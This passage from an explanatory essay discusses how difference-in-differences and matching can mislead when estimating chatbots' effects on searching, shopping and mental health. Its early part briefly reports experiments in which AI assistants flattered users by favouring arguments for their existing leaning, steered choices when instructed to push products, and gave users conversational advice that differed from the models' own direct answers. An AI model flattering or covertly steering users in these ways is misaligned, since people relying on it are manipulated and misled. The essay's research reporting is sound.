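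An ordinary assistant has no instruction to push a random product, so the 26.8% is probably a better guide to everyday use than the 61.2%. The 61.2% shows what a shop could do by giving its assistant such an instruction. The choice also mattered little to most readers. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book, only about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers also asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas in the Scrunch panel a web search is the most common route from a recommendation to a shop.

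Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied a more important decision, how to invest a pension. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investments. They then showed each person one of two AI-written portfolios, chosen at random, and let them make changes. GPT-4 Turbo had produced the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o the safer one, but they told participants only that an AI had made the portfolio.

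People's final portfolios differed by about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. If one recommendation had put 70% into shares and the other 20%, the two groups would have ended up about 18 points apart. Because everyone received advice, the comparison excludes any effect of simply having a second chance to decide. This experiment is the closest to a comparison of two assistants that tend to recommend different things.

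Participants in this study received advice they hadn't requested and couldn't ask questions about, and everyone in a group got the same advice. In everyday use, people ask for advice when they want it and can argue with it. The models also date from 2024. Still, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, even though they had already made their own choices and their bonus depended on the result.

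### Randomising whether people get advice

Many researchers worry that assistants flatter users and so push them further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting a company's earnings. Each person did ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after a short chat with an AI, as randomly assigned.

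The AI raised 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it, yet the chat brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced that gap by 0.22. When the AI was instructed to be more supportive, the gap was about the same as without a chat.

This result should worry anyone who plans to study a usage log. People who leaned towards a higher number came down by 0.113 standard deviations, and people who leaned towards a lower one went up by 0.103. With equal numbers on each side, the average choice changes by

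$$\frac{-0.113 + 0.103}{2} = -0.005$$

standard deviations, which is practically nothing. A supermarket assistant could likewise talk some bargain hunters into branded coffee and some brand loyalists into the store's own. The average store-brand share would stay the same, and difference-in-differences would report no effect on customers whose choices had changed a good deal. Estimating the effect separately for customers who began with high and low shares would reveal it. Both kinds of customer would drift towards the average anyway, but so would their matches, and the subtraction would remove the drift.

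Conlon and Schwardmann also measured a form of selection that logs cannot show. Before the random assignment, they asked people whether they would rather use the AI for the current task or save it for a later one. The chat narrowed the gap at least as much on tasks where people wanted the AI's help as on tasks where they did not. This result concerns which tasks people bring to an AI, not which people use one.

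Few of the tasks resemble shopping. In the closest one, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, with no real money involved. It was the only task where the chat seemed to push people further apart (p = 0.054), and with 30 tasks, one such result could easily be chance. The chats were also rather artificial, since the researchers supplied an opening message that stated the person's leaning and paid participants a bonus for staying engaged.

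Self-reports suggest that people often follow AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which 75% of participants who had discussed a personal issue with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. Nobody checked what they did, and some may already have been planning to do what it advised.

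In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

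That does not show that the advice had no effect. The 95% interval calculated from the published test statistic runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more given with AI advice than with no advice, and £10 is a third of what people gave without advice. An average can also hide opposite effects on different people, as it would have in the sycophancy experiment.

This chatbot had no instruction to persuade anyone, so the conversations were closer to ordinary use than those about sponsored books. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an amount about two thirds of the time, averaging £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Again, the model's direct answers did not reliably indicate what it would tell users. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the people it talked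 to.

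## When do parallel trends fail for chatbot users?

Nobody can observe what adopters would have done without a chatbot, so the case for parallel trends depends on why people start using one when they do. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which reasons are compatible with the assumption. Let $\omega_i$ stand for everything that person $i$ acts on when deciding whether to adopt, such as a taste for gadgets, this week's workload or a friend's advice. Parallel trends holds for every possible way of acting on this information if and only if

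$$E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid \omega_i] = E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0)].$$

Parallel trends hold if nothing people consider when deciding whether to use the chatbot predicts how much their behaviour would have changed without it. A researcher needs to know what people consider, but not exactly how they decide. If this condition fails, parallel trends hold only if the errors happen to cancel.

How demanding the parallel trends assumption is depends on what people base their decision to use a chatbot on. Suppose someone's weekly searches without a chatbot are $Y_{i,t}(0) = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$, where $\alpha_i$ is the person's lasting level, $\lambda_t$ is a shift common to everyone, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is a rise or fall specific to that person in that week, caused by a busy week, for example.

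| What people act on | What parallel trends requires | Meaning for weekly searches |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting traits | $E[\varepsilon_{i,2} \mid \alpha_i] = E[\varepsilon_{i,1} \mid \alpha_i]$ | Gadget lovers would have changed as much as everyone else |
| Everything so far, including recent ups and downs | $E[\varepsilon_{i,2} \mid \text{past}] = \varepsilon_{i,1}$ | Someone 10 searches above normal would stay 10 above, on average |
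| The chatbot's benefit to them, $\tau_i$, and its cost, $\kappa_i$ | $E[\varepsilon_{i,2} \mid \tau_i, \kappa_i] = E[\varepsilon_{i,1} \mid \tau_i, \kappa_i]$ | People who stand to gain most are not heading for a busier or quieter time |
| Anything, including the future | $\varepsilon_{i,2} = \varepsilon_{i,1}$ | Nobody ever departs from the common trend |

Real data can't realistically meet the last condition, so anyone who uses difference-in-differences is assuming something about selection. For people who react to recent events, the condition is that the series is a martingale, meaning its best forecast is its current value. Searches don't meet this condition if they tend to fall after a busy week.

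Ghanem and colleagues also derive the size of the error. If a fraction $\rho$ of any difference between people carries over to the next period, then

$$\text{bias} = (\rho - 1)\times(\text{gap before onset}) + (\text{gap in later surprises}),$$

where "later surprises" are whatever happens after onset that the past did not predict. Under exact parallel trends, the gap before onset is harmless. Otherwise it matters a great deal. If Padilla and colleagues had compared adopters with the wider panel, which made about 25 fewer searches a week, and 70% of that gap carried over, they would have found a fall of about 7.5 searches with no effect at all. That is as large as the fall of 7.1 they reported.

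### Trying a chatbot, then staying or leaving

People usually try a chatbot, learn what it is good for, and then keep using it or stop. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (Marx, Tamer and Tang, 2023) examines when parallel trends can hold if people learn and look ahead in this way. The answer depends mainly on what they learn about.

Suppose Ana knows from long experience how well a search engine serves her, and she tries a chatbot to see whether it is better. She stays if she likes it. Parallel trends can survive this, provided that her experience with the chatbot gives no clue to how much she would have searched without it:

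$$E[Y_{i,2}(0) \mid Y_{i,1}(1), U_i] = E[Y_{i,2}(0) \mid U_i].$$

Here $U_i$ is what she knew at the start and $Y_{i,1}(1)$ is what happened while she was using the chatbot. Trying it purely out of curiosity is also harmless in itself, because she cannot act on a discovery she has not yet made. (The full result needs further conditions, including that what she knew at the start does not predict her trend.)

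Ben learns about his old method instead. After a month of frustrating searches, he concludes that searching no longer works for him and switches to the chatbot. His decision depends on his past outcomes without the chatbot. Marx and colleagues show that parallel trends fails in this situation, except in special cases such as when the learning never changes anyone's decision. A bad month tends to be followed by a better one even without the chatbot, and the study would attribute that improvement to the chatbot.

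Leaving raises the same issue. Ana might stop using the chatbot because its answers were wrong, while someone else might stop because he was using it to find a job and has now found one. Both appear in the log as a last visit. If many people leave for the second reason, a rule that requires several weeks of use again selects people with a lasting need. Ana's decision may also depend partly on her need, since a chatbot probably feels most useful in weeks when people have many questions.

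### A need that brings people to the chatbot

An invented job hunter normally makes 35 searches a week. In the week before he tries a chatbot, the job hunt pushes this up to 45. He then gets an offer, and his searches return to 35, as they would have done without the chatbot. The comparison group makes 35 searches throughout, so

$$\hat{\tau} = (35 - 45) - (35 - 35) = -10.$$

The study reports that the chatbot replaced 10 searches a week, but it actually replaced none. The bias formula gives the same error, because the gap before onset was 10 searches a week and none of it carried over, so the bias is $(0-1)\times 10 = -10$.

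Labour economists call the mirror image of this problem Ashenfelter's dip. In 1978, Orley Ashenfelter found that the earnings of people who joined US job-training programmes had typically fallen in the year before they joined. As Marx and colleagues recount, the government had told officials to enrol unemployed workers, who were also the people most likely to want training. Some of these workers' earnings would have recovered without the training, but a difference-in-differences estimate includes that recovery in the effect of the training.

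In an extreme case, everyone without a job enrols in the course and nobody with a job does. Employment can then only rise among trainees and only fall among everyone else. Suppose the course has no effect, 40% of the unemployed would have found work anyway, and 10% of the employed would have lost their jobs. The estimated effect is still 40 − (−10) = 50 percentage points.

The error can be large in real data too. In a randomised trial, the National Supported Work programme, a US training scheme of the 1970s, raised yearly earnings by an estimated \$1,794. When Ghanem and colleagues compared 185 of its trainees with 15,992 people from outside the trial, difference-in-differences gave \$3,621. The trainees had earned \$12,119 less than the comparison group before the programme, and the researchers estimate that only 60% to 70% of such differences persist. The shrinking gap alone would have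 inflated the estimate by between \$3,700 and \$4,800. The actual error was \$1,827, so something else must have lowered the estimate. Adjusting for age, education and a few other traits halved the initial gap and brought the estimate down to \$2,436.

For chatbot users, even the direction of the error depends on timing. In this table, the job hunt always adds 10 searches a week, and the chatbot has no effect.

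| When the job hunt takes place | Searches in the week before onset | Searches after onset | Estimate | Visible before onset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only before onset | 45 | 35 | −10 | Yes |
| Before and after onset | 45 | 45 | 0 | Yes |
| Only after onset | 35 | 45 | +10 | No |

Other needs last for different lengths of time. Exam preparation ends on a known date, while a chronic illness may change what someone reads and buys for years.

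### Busy people do more of everything

Some of the error arises even when people have no particular motive for trying a chatbot. People try chatbots while they are online, which is also when they search, shop and read the news. *Here, there, and everywhere* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2011) named this activity bias, based on experiments with online advertising. In one, people searched for the advertised brand much more on the day they saw its ad than on earlier days, for reasons unrelated to the ad. In another, people were far more likely to sign up at a competitor's website on the day they saw the ad, but random assignment showed that the ad had caused hardly any of those sign-ups.

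Suppose a user is online three days a week and makes ten searches on each of those days, so she averages about 4.3 searches a day over the week. She can only discover a chatbot on a day when she is online, and on that day she makes ten searches as usual. If we compare that day with her average, it looks as if the chatbot added 5.7 searches. Matching her with a user who has the same average does not solve the problem, because that user may well be offline that day.

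Weekly data reduce the bias but don't remove it, because people still have holidays and deadlines. The bias can also outlast the week of onset. If the researcher compares every later week with an unusually busy one, ordinary weeks look like a decline. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2013) warn in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that comparing exposed with unexposed people misleads when the two groups differ in how much they browse or intend to buy.

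### Changing behaviour before the first chat

An employee learns on Monday that her company will give everyone a chatbot next week. She normally makes 35 searches a week, but this week she saves five questions for the chatbot and makes only 30. Once she has it, she makes 25. The true effect is 10 fewer searches a week, but the estimate is 25 − 30 = −5, because the baseline week already includes half of the drop.

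This breaks the no-anticipation assumption. For people who adopt in period 2, it is

$$E[Y_{i,1}(0,0) \mid \text{adopters}] = E[Y_{i,1}(0,1) \mid \text{adopters}],$$

where the two numbers in brackets record whether the person uses the chatbot in periods 1 and 2. Expecting a chatbot to be useful and adopting it for that reason does not violate the assumption. The trouble comes from changing one's behaviour in advance.

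Someone who tries a chatbot on impulse has no time to change their behavior beforehand, so anticipation mostly matters when people know the date in advance. For example, ChatGPT users without an account could have read about ChatGPT Search for about three months before they got it. Moving the baseline back to before anyone could have reacted helps, but Sant'Anna (2025), in *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*, notes that parallel trends must then also hold in the weeks between the new baseline and treatment. If the no-anticipation and parallel trends assumptions both fail, this may not be visible in the data.

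### An assistant that changes during the study

Suppose an old model reduces searches by 2 a week, and a new one released in April reduces them by 8. People who start in January show an effect of −2 in their first month and −8 in their fourth. People who start in April show −8 from the beginning. With equal numbers in each group, the average effect grows from −5 in the first month of use to −8 in the fourth. A researcher could easily conclude that people get better at using chatbots, when the new model caused all of the growth.

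This does not violate parallel trends, which concerns only what would have happened without the chatbot. The estimates are correct, but they mix the effects of two products. Estimating the effect separately for each starting group and calendar month would show the change in April for every group.

Updates to other products are a greater threat to parallel trends. If a search engine starts putting AI-written answers above its links, both groups' behaviour changes. Adopters may ask more of the questions the search engine now answers, so their searches might have fallen further than the comparison group's even if they had never opened a chatbot.

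### Counting in searches or in percentages

Suppose adopters go from 40 searches a week to 30, and the comparison group goes from 20 to 12. Counted in searches, the effect is −10 − (−8) = −2, so the chatbot seems to reduce searching. In proportions, adopters kept 75% of their searches and the comparison group kept 60%. Since 0.75/0.60 = 1.25, the chatbot now seems to *raise* searching by 25%. In logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, the estimate is

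$$\ln\frac{30}{40} - \ln\frac{12}{20} \approx -0.29 + 0.51 = 0.22.$$

The first calculation assumes that adopters would have lost 8 searches without the chatbot, and the second assumes that they would have lost 40%, or 16 searches. As in the supermarket example, we cannot tell from the arithmetic which assumption is right, and the formulas at the start of this section apply only once we have chosen a scale.

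The two estimates conflict because the groups started at different levels. If the comparison group had also started at 40 and lost 8 searches, the estimates would have been −2 searches and about −6%, and the researcher would at least know the direction. Logarithms also can't be used for weeks with no searches, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Some researchers add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, but this treats a change from 0 to 1 as equal to a change from 99 to 199.

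### What a flat line before onset can reveal

Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the groups' outcomes followed parallel trends before onset. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2026), in *When should pre-trends be parallel?*, show that the value of this evidence depends on why people adopt. It can be informative if people adopt only because of lasting traits and outcomes arise in the same way before and after onset.

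If people adopt the assistant in response to recent events, the pre-trends test can reject a sound design. The job hunt that continued before and after onset created a visible bump before onset, yet the estimate of zero was correct. If people adopt because they expect to benefit in the coming weeks, the test can pass when parallel trends is false, as it would for the job hunt that began at onset. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) describes another way this can happen. When each period's outcome depends on the previous one, trends can be exactly parallel before onset and not after, so the test would miss the problem even with unlimited data. The job-training data also passed the test, with a difference in trends before the programme of only \$198 and a standard error of \$280.

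A statistical test can miss a drift that is present before onset. Suppose adopters' searches rise by 2 a month relative to the comparison group's, both before and after onset. The researcher has two months of data before onset, and the estimated change between them has a standard error of 2. A test at the usual 5% level detects the drift only 17% of the time. When the test misses it, the estimate for the first month of use is still too high by 2 on average.

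*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) also warns that passing a pre-trend test can make the error worse, and it examines both problems in simulations based on papers from leading economics journals. In the example, a study is more likely to pass if adopters' searches happen to be low in the last month before onset, because this hides the rise. That month is also the baseline, so a low value makes the following months look even higher. Among the studies that pass, the average error is about 2.3 instead of 2.

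As Roth and colleagues note, the usual test presumes parallel trends until there is strong evidence against them, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes tests that require evidence that any difference in trends is negligible. With a standard error of 2, even an estimated drift of zero would have a 90% interval from −3.3 to +3.3. A researcher who considers a drift of up to 1 negligible could not conclude from this that the drift is negligible. The paper also reanalyses an influential study of police presence and car theft, and concludes that differences in trends too small for the usual tests to detect might explain the study's result.

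By this standard, most of the passed tests in the search studies are weak evidence for parallel trends. A failed test is easier to interpret, at least when the change is as large as the rise in visits to brand websites before an assistant had named the brand.

### How much drift would undo an estimate?

Parallel trends is unlikely to hold exactly, so it makes sense to ask how far it could fail before the conclusion changes. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a method for this in 2023. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would exist between the groups in period $t$ if nobody used the chatbot, with period 0 as the last one before onset. One version of the method assumes that

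$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar{M} \times \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \quad \text{for } t \ge 0.$$

After onset, the gap may shift from one period to the next by at most $\bar{M}$ times its largest shift before onset. Setting $\bar{M} = 0$ gives parallel trends, and setting $\bar{M} = 1$ allows shifts as large as the largest one before onset.

Suppose the largest past shift was 1 search a week and the estimated effect is −3 in every month after onset. If we ignore sampling error and set $\bar{M} = 1$, the gap could have moved by up to 1 on its own in the first month, so the effect lies between −4 and −2. After four months, these shifts could have added up to 4, so the effect lies between −7 and +1. The estimate is therefore fairly convincing after one month but compatible with no effect after four. As $\bar{M}$ increases, the range first reaches zero at $\bar{M} = 3$ after one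 month and at $\bar{M} = 0.75$ after four.

Mendez (2026), in *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, applies the method to the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The estimated rise in insurance coverage is 6.18 percentage points, and the conclusion holds until $\bar{M}$ is between 1.5 and 2. Estimates of chatbots' long-run effects would probably be less robust. The fall of 7.1 searches reported by Padilla and colleagues comes, on average, about 34 weeks after onset, so a drift of 0.2 searches a week, always in the same direction, would produce it.

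That is a strict standard, since few gaps drift in one direction for 34 weeks. Another version of the method extends the earlier trend in a straight line and limits how much its slope may change. This suits Shop B, the invented supermarket whose gap was already growing by 1.3 points a month. Extending the line accounts for the whole later rise, so the estimated effect is zero.

Neither version accounts for a need that begins at onset. In Shop A the gap was flat beforehand, so the largest past shift was zero. The range is therefore a single number for any $\bar{M}$, even if every adopter's rent went up that month. The method assumes that past shifts are a guide to later ones, and that assumption fails for people who turn to a chatbot *because* something has just changed.

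Knowledge of how people decide can sometimes give a more useful range. Marx and colleagues derive one for cases like job training, and it can be adapted to the job hunter by reversing the signs. For people who adopt in an unusually busy week, it seems reasonable to assume that, without the chatbot, they would later have searched at least as much as the comparison group, and that their searches would have fallen at least as much as its searches did. The effect then lies between the difference-in-differences estimate, −10, and the simple gap after onset, 35 − 35 = 0. The true effect of zero is at the edge of that range.

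### Remedies for each failure

| Problem | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A need that ends around onset | A baseline several weeks before onset | The estimate is wrong if the need lasts |
| A need that lasts | Comparison users who developed the same need in the same week | The need must show in the log before onset |
| A need that begins at onset | A starting date chosen by someone else | Such dates are rare, and they answer a narrower question |
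| Activity bias | Comparison users who were active in the same week | They may have been active for other reasons |
| Anticipation | A baseline from before people knew the date | Parallel trends must hold for longer |
| A changing assistant | Separate estimates by version and calendar month | Each estimate relies on fewer people |
| Levels or percentages | Groups with the same starting level, and results on both scales | The size of the effect may still differ |
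| Slow drift | Bounds on how far the gap could have moved | The range widens with every period |

An earlier baseline corrects the estimate for the job hunter who stopped looking before onset, changing it from −10 to 0, but it biases the estimate for the one who kept looking, changing it from a correct 0 to +10. The researcher therefore needs to know whether the need lasted, which searches for "CV template" or "interview questions" might show. If anticipation is also possible, *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) offers bounds that allow the parallel trends and no-anticipation assumptions to fail at the same time.

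Closing the gap between the groups before onset also reduces the bias, because the bias formula multiplies that gap by the share that does not carry over. In Ghanem and colleagues' analysis of the Medicaid expansion, adjusting for county characteristics reduced the gap from 53.7 deaths per 100,000 people to 3.5, so imperfect carry-over could add little bias. Matching chatbot users on an unusually busy week would also close the gap, but it can introduce a different bias through regression to the mean.

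## Does matching make chatbot users comparable?

Good covariate balance shows that matched groups are alike in what the log records, but they may still differ in what led one group to adopt an assistant. Data from a platform that records a lot about its users show how much a short list of matching variables can miss. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* covers 31 million people who logged in to Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, during two weeks of July 2025. About 6% had tried its built-in assistant, Wendao.

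| Characteristic | Lower adoption | Higher adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 24: 4.6% | 50 and over: 10.7% |
| Gender | Men: 6.0% | Women: 7.1% |
| Loyalty status | Silver: 4.7% | Black Diamond: 12.8% |

Early users of general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT tended to be younger and male, so matching variables that suit one assistant may not suit another.

Adopters also used Ctrip far more, averaging 797 minutes logged in and 150 searches, compared with 355 minutes and 67 searches for everyone else. The researchers trained a random forest to tell adopters from non-adopters. With demographic information alone, its area under the curve was 0.635, not much better than guessing. When they added measures of engagement, it rose to 0.962. A researcher whose log held only age and gender could balance both perfectly and still be comparing heavy users of the app with light users.

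The 0.962 probably overstates how well anyone could predict adoption in advance. The activity data run from 10 June to 15 August, but people counted as adopters if they had tried the assistant by 10 July, and many had done so before June. Using the assistant may therefore have caused some of their extra activity. Heavy users also see the assistant's icon more often. Matching on activity is enough if two equally active customers differ only in whether they happened to notice the icon, but not if one of them opened the assistant because she had just decided to get married abroad.

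### A study of AI companions

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied matching and difference-in-differences to users of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Using the discussion site Reddit as their log, they searched 47,923 posts in the largest Replika forum for "my Replika" and "my Rep" and found 3,451 users. They defined onset as the day a person first posted or commented in any Replika forum, and collected everything each person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

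They compared these people with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in general forums but not about AI. People in the general group had no onset, so the researchers gave each of them a random date, drawn to follow the same calendar pattern as the Replika users' onset dates.

Yuan and colleagues calculated the propensity score from posting activity, the 500 most common words, psychological categories of words, and earlier signs of distress. They divided the scores into 100 equal bands and compared people within each band instead of forming pairs. They dropped bands with fewer than five people from either group, which left 70 bands and 1,984 Replika users.

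The study measured its main outcomes with software trained to recognise posts like those in forums about loneliness, depression and suicide. The software classified about 90% of test posts correctly. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates in per cent, as the study reports them.

| Change among Replika users relative to... | Users of other chatbots | Voice-assistant users | General Reddit users |
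|---|---|---|---|
| Posts expressing loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Posts expressing depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Posts expressing suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Interpersonal language | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |
| Pleasantness of grief-related language | +6.68 | +7.58 | −2.54 (not significant) |
| Posting frequency | −30.23 | +49.66 | −12.79 |

Expressions of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts rose among Replika users relative to all three comparison groups, which is more convincing than a rise relative to one. But the sign of the estimated change in posting frequency depended on the comparison group. Replika users' posting fell substantially relative to users of other chatbots and rose substantially relative to voice-assistant users, and both results are highly significant.

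Matching reduced the largest standardised mean difference from 0.42 to 0.23. This is within the researchers' own limit of 0.25, but above the 0.2 limit used in the campus food study and more than twice the stricter limit of 0.1. They report only the largest value, and an imbalance of 0.23 in earlier loneliness would be more worrying than the same imbalance in the use of a common word.

I would worry more about why people turned to Replika.

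In the 18 interviews that accompany the study, many users said they started using a companion app when they were lonely, working remotely or without other support, and one had chosen a character who resembled a late partner. A bereavement would make someone's posts sadder and lonelier whether or not they downloaded an app. Matching on earlier posts and subtracting the matched users' change don't remove the effect of a need that begins around the time someone starts using the app.

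The date of a first post is also a poor guide to when someone began using Replika. A person might chat with it for months and join a forum only when something goes wrong. In early 2023 the company abruptly removed erotic roleplay, which Yuan and colleagues note distressed many users. Anyone who first posted about Replika then would look more distressed after onset, and distress at losing a companion would be mistaken for an effect of taking one up. Posts in Replika forums also begin at onset by definition, and the researchers do not mention excluding them from the outcomes. A user who writes there that her Replika helps with her loneliness may therefore add to the loneliness count.

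The study checked parallel trends using smoothed curves, which could easily hide a modest drift. It also matched users on earlier levels of the outcomes, which can create a difference where none existed.

### How matching can create an effect

In a hypothetical shop, future adopters of an AI assistant buy an average of 14 store-brand items a month, and non-adopters buy 10. These averages are stable, and the assistant has no effect. A researcher wants both groups to start at the same level, so she picks adopters and non-adopters who each bought 12 items last month.

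Adopters who bought 12 were, on average, having a quiet month, and non-adopters who bought 12 were having a busy one. If half of a user's deviation from their group's average persists, the next month looks like this:

| Items a month (invented figures) | Group's usual average | Matched month | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 14 | 12 | 14 − 0.5 × 2 = 13 |
| Non-adopters | 10 | 12 | 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 |
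| Gap | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The matched estimate is (13 − 12) − (11 − 12) = 2 items, although the assistant did nothing. Without matching, the estimate is (14 − 14) − (10 − 10) = 0, which is correct. This is regression to the mean, with each group returning towards a different mean. If a fraction $\rho$ of each deviation persists and the groups' usual averages are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, then

$$\text{bias} = (1-\rho)(\mu_1-\mu_0) = 0.5 \times 4 = 2.$$

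The matching level cancels out of the formula, so the researcher would get the same false effect by matching everyone at 11 or at 13.

Daw and Hatfield (2018) demonstrated the problem by simulating an intervention that had no effect. The bias is larger when the groups' usual levels are further apart and when deviations from those levels are less persistent. Zeldow and Hatfield warn that matching on any other characteristic that varies over time carries the same risk, which would include time spent on an app. If the 442-minute gap on Ctrip is lasting and half of a person's deviation persists, matching adopters and non-adopters on login time would produce a false rise of 221 minutes, which a company might well attribute to its assistant.

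The same matching can also give the right answer. Suppose the assistant has no effect and both groups usually buy 10 items a month, but adopters bought 14 last month only because they had guests. If adopters fall to 12 next month while non-adopters stay at 10, the unmatched estimate is −2. Non-adopters who bought 14 last month would also fall to 12, so comparing adopters with them gives the correct estimate of zero.

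In both cases, the logged numbers for the month before onset are 14 and 10. Whether to match depends on whether the gap is lasting, and a researcher can judge that only from earlier months.

### When matching on past outcomes still pays

Parallel trends often fails to begin with, so matching on past outcomes may remove more bias than it adds. Ham and Miratrix work out when. In the simplest version of their model, one hidden, lasting trait $\theta_i$, such as a taste for bargains, affects the outcome without the assistant:

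$$Y_{i,t}(0) = \beta_{0,t} + \beta_t\theta_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $\beta_{0,t}$ is a level common to everyone, $\beta_t$ is how strongly the trait affects purchases in period $t$, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is noise. Let $\delta$ be the difference in the average trait between adopters and non-adopters. With period 0 before onset and period 1 after it, the biases are

$$\text{unmatched: } (\beta_1-\beta_0)\,\delta, \qquad \text{matched on the past outcome: } \beta_1\,\delta\,(1-r).$$

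The quantity $r$ is the reliability of the past outcome, meaning the share of its variation within a group that comes from the lasting trait and not from noise:

$$r = \frac{\beta_0^2\sigma_\theta^2}{\beta_0^2\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $r = 1$, matching on past purchases is as good as matching on the taste for bargains itself. If $r = 0$, the researcher is matching on noise. Matching on the past outcome gives a bias no larger than leaving it out when

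$$r \ge 1-|1-s|, \qquad s = \beta_0/\beta_1.$$

In the shop, $\delta = 4$, $r = 0.5$, and the trait matters equally in both months, so $s = 1$ and matching can only add bias. Suppose instead that a price rise triples the importance of a taste for bargains, from $\beta_0 = 1$ to $\beta_1 = 3$. Matching then reduces the bias from 8 items to 6. With a reliability of 0.5, matching reduces the bias if the trait's influence more than doubles or falls by more than a third.

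Usage logs usually cover many periods, which helps because matching on several past outcomes averages out noise. A reliability of 0.5 with one month rises to 0.67 with two, 0.75 with three and about 0.92 with twelve. With twelve months, the false effect in the shop example would shrink from 2 items to 0.3. This assumes that each month's noise is independent, so a busy spell lasting half a year would remove much of the improvement.

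For lasting characteristics such as household size, Ham and Miratrix recommend matching by default, although it can do harm if two biases were cancelling each other out. In the study of departing school principals, they estimate that matching on school characteristics removed bias worth about a third of the reported effect. Adding six years of past test scores removed less than a tenth. The reliability (0.937) barely exceeded $s$ (0.936), so the case for using past scores was weak, and only 53% of resampled datasets supported it. Past outcomes seem to have helped more in an example from *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences When Parallel Trends is Violated* (2025), where matching on recorded characteristics removed an estimated bias of about 0.025, a quarter of the reported effect, and past outcomes removed about another 0.025.

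Researchers cannot use an event study to check whether matching worked. In the shop example, the gap between the matched groups is zero before onset and 2 items after it, the same pattern a real effect would produce. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) found in simulations that testing for parallel trends in a matched sample does not reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful matching. It recommends reporting matched and unmatched estimates side by side.

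Matching users on their earlier outcomes also removes nearly all the information that earlier trends give about hidden bias, because it forces the earlier gap to zero. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) uses differences in trend before users adopt the assistant, when it cannot have had any effect, to judge how much bias unrecorded drivers might cause later. Even without matching, those differences reflect only the combined strength of several factors, including how well the hidden driver predicts adoption.

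One remedy is to match on purchases from two months before onset and use the month just before onset as the baseline. By then the shop's adopters would already be back at 13 items and its non-adopters at 11. If the remaining half of each deviation is lasting, the bias disappears, but if deviations keep halving every month, the bias falls from 2 items to 1.

Another approach is to match on characteristics that predict how people will react to later events. Basu and Small (2020), in *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis*, did this for 32 Appalachian counties where companies mine coal by removing mountaintops. These counties were poorer and more rural than the 396 other counties, so the opioid crisis and the 2008 recession may have hit them harder even without mining. Basu and Small matched on poverty, education and rurality, but not on earlier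 death rates. Their interval for the effect on mortality ran from a small benefit to substantial harm. For chatbot users, the equivalent might be occupation or student status, which predict who will search less when term ends.

### What this means for the campus food study

Gligorić and colleagues matched people on the same healthiness score that they used as the baseline. People who later joined healthy eaters led on this score by 0.301 standard deviations before matching and by 0.023 after.

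If the original gap was lasting, matching tended to pair a usually healthy eater in a bad half-year with a usually unhealthy eater in a good one. Both would then return to their usual habits. The usually healthy eater, who had the healthy partner, would seem to improve relative to the other, which is what the study found.

Gligorić and colleagues did not estimate the size of this drift, but their figures allow a rough calculation. In their regression on the matched users, a person one standard deviation healthier than average before onset was 0.43 standard deviations healthier afterwards (95% interval 0.36 to 0.49). Taking 0.43 as the share of a deviation that persists gives

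$$(1-0.43)\times(0.301-0.023)\approx 0.16 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

To compare this false effect with the reported effect of 0.051, we need the standard deviation of the scores, which the study does not give. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.014. With 415 people in each group, the standard deviation would be about 0.14 if the regression treated all 1,660 data points as independent, or 0.19 if it accounted for each person appearing twice. The false effect would then be 0.023 to 0.030, roughly half the reported effect. Subtracting it leaves an effect of 0.02 to 0.03, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

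This is a guess at how large the problem could be, and it depends on several assumptions:

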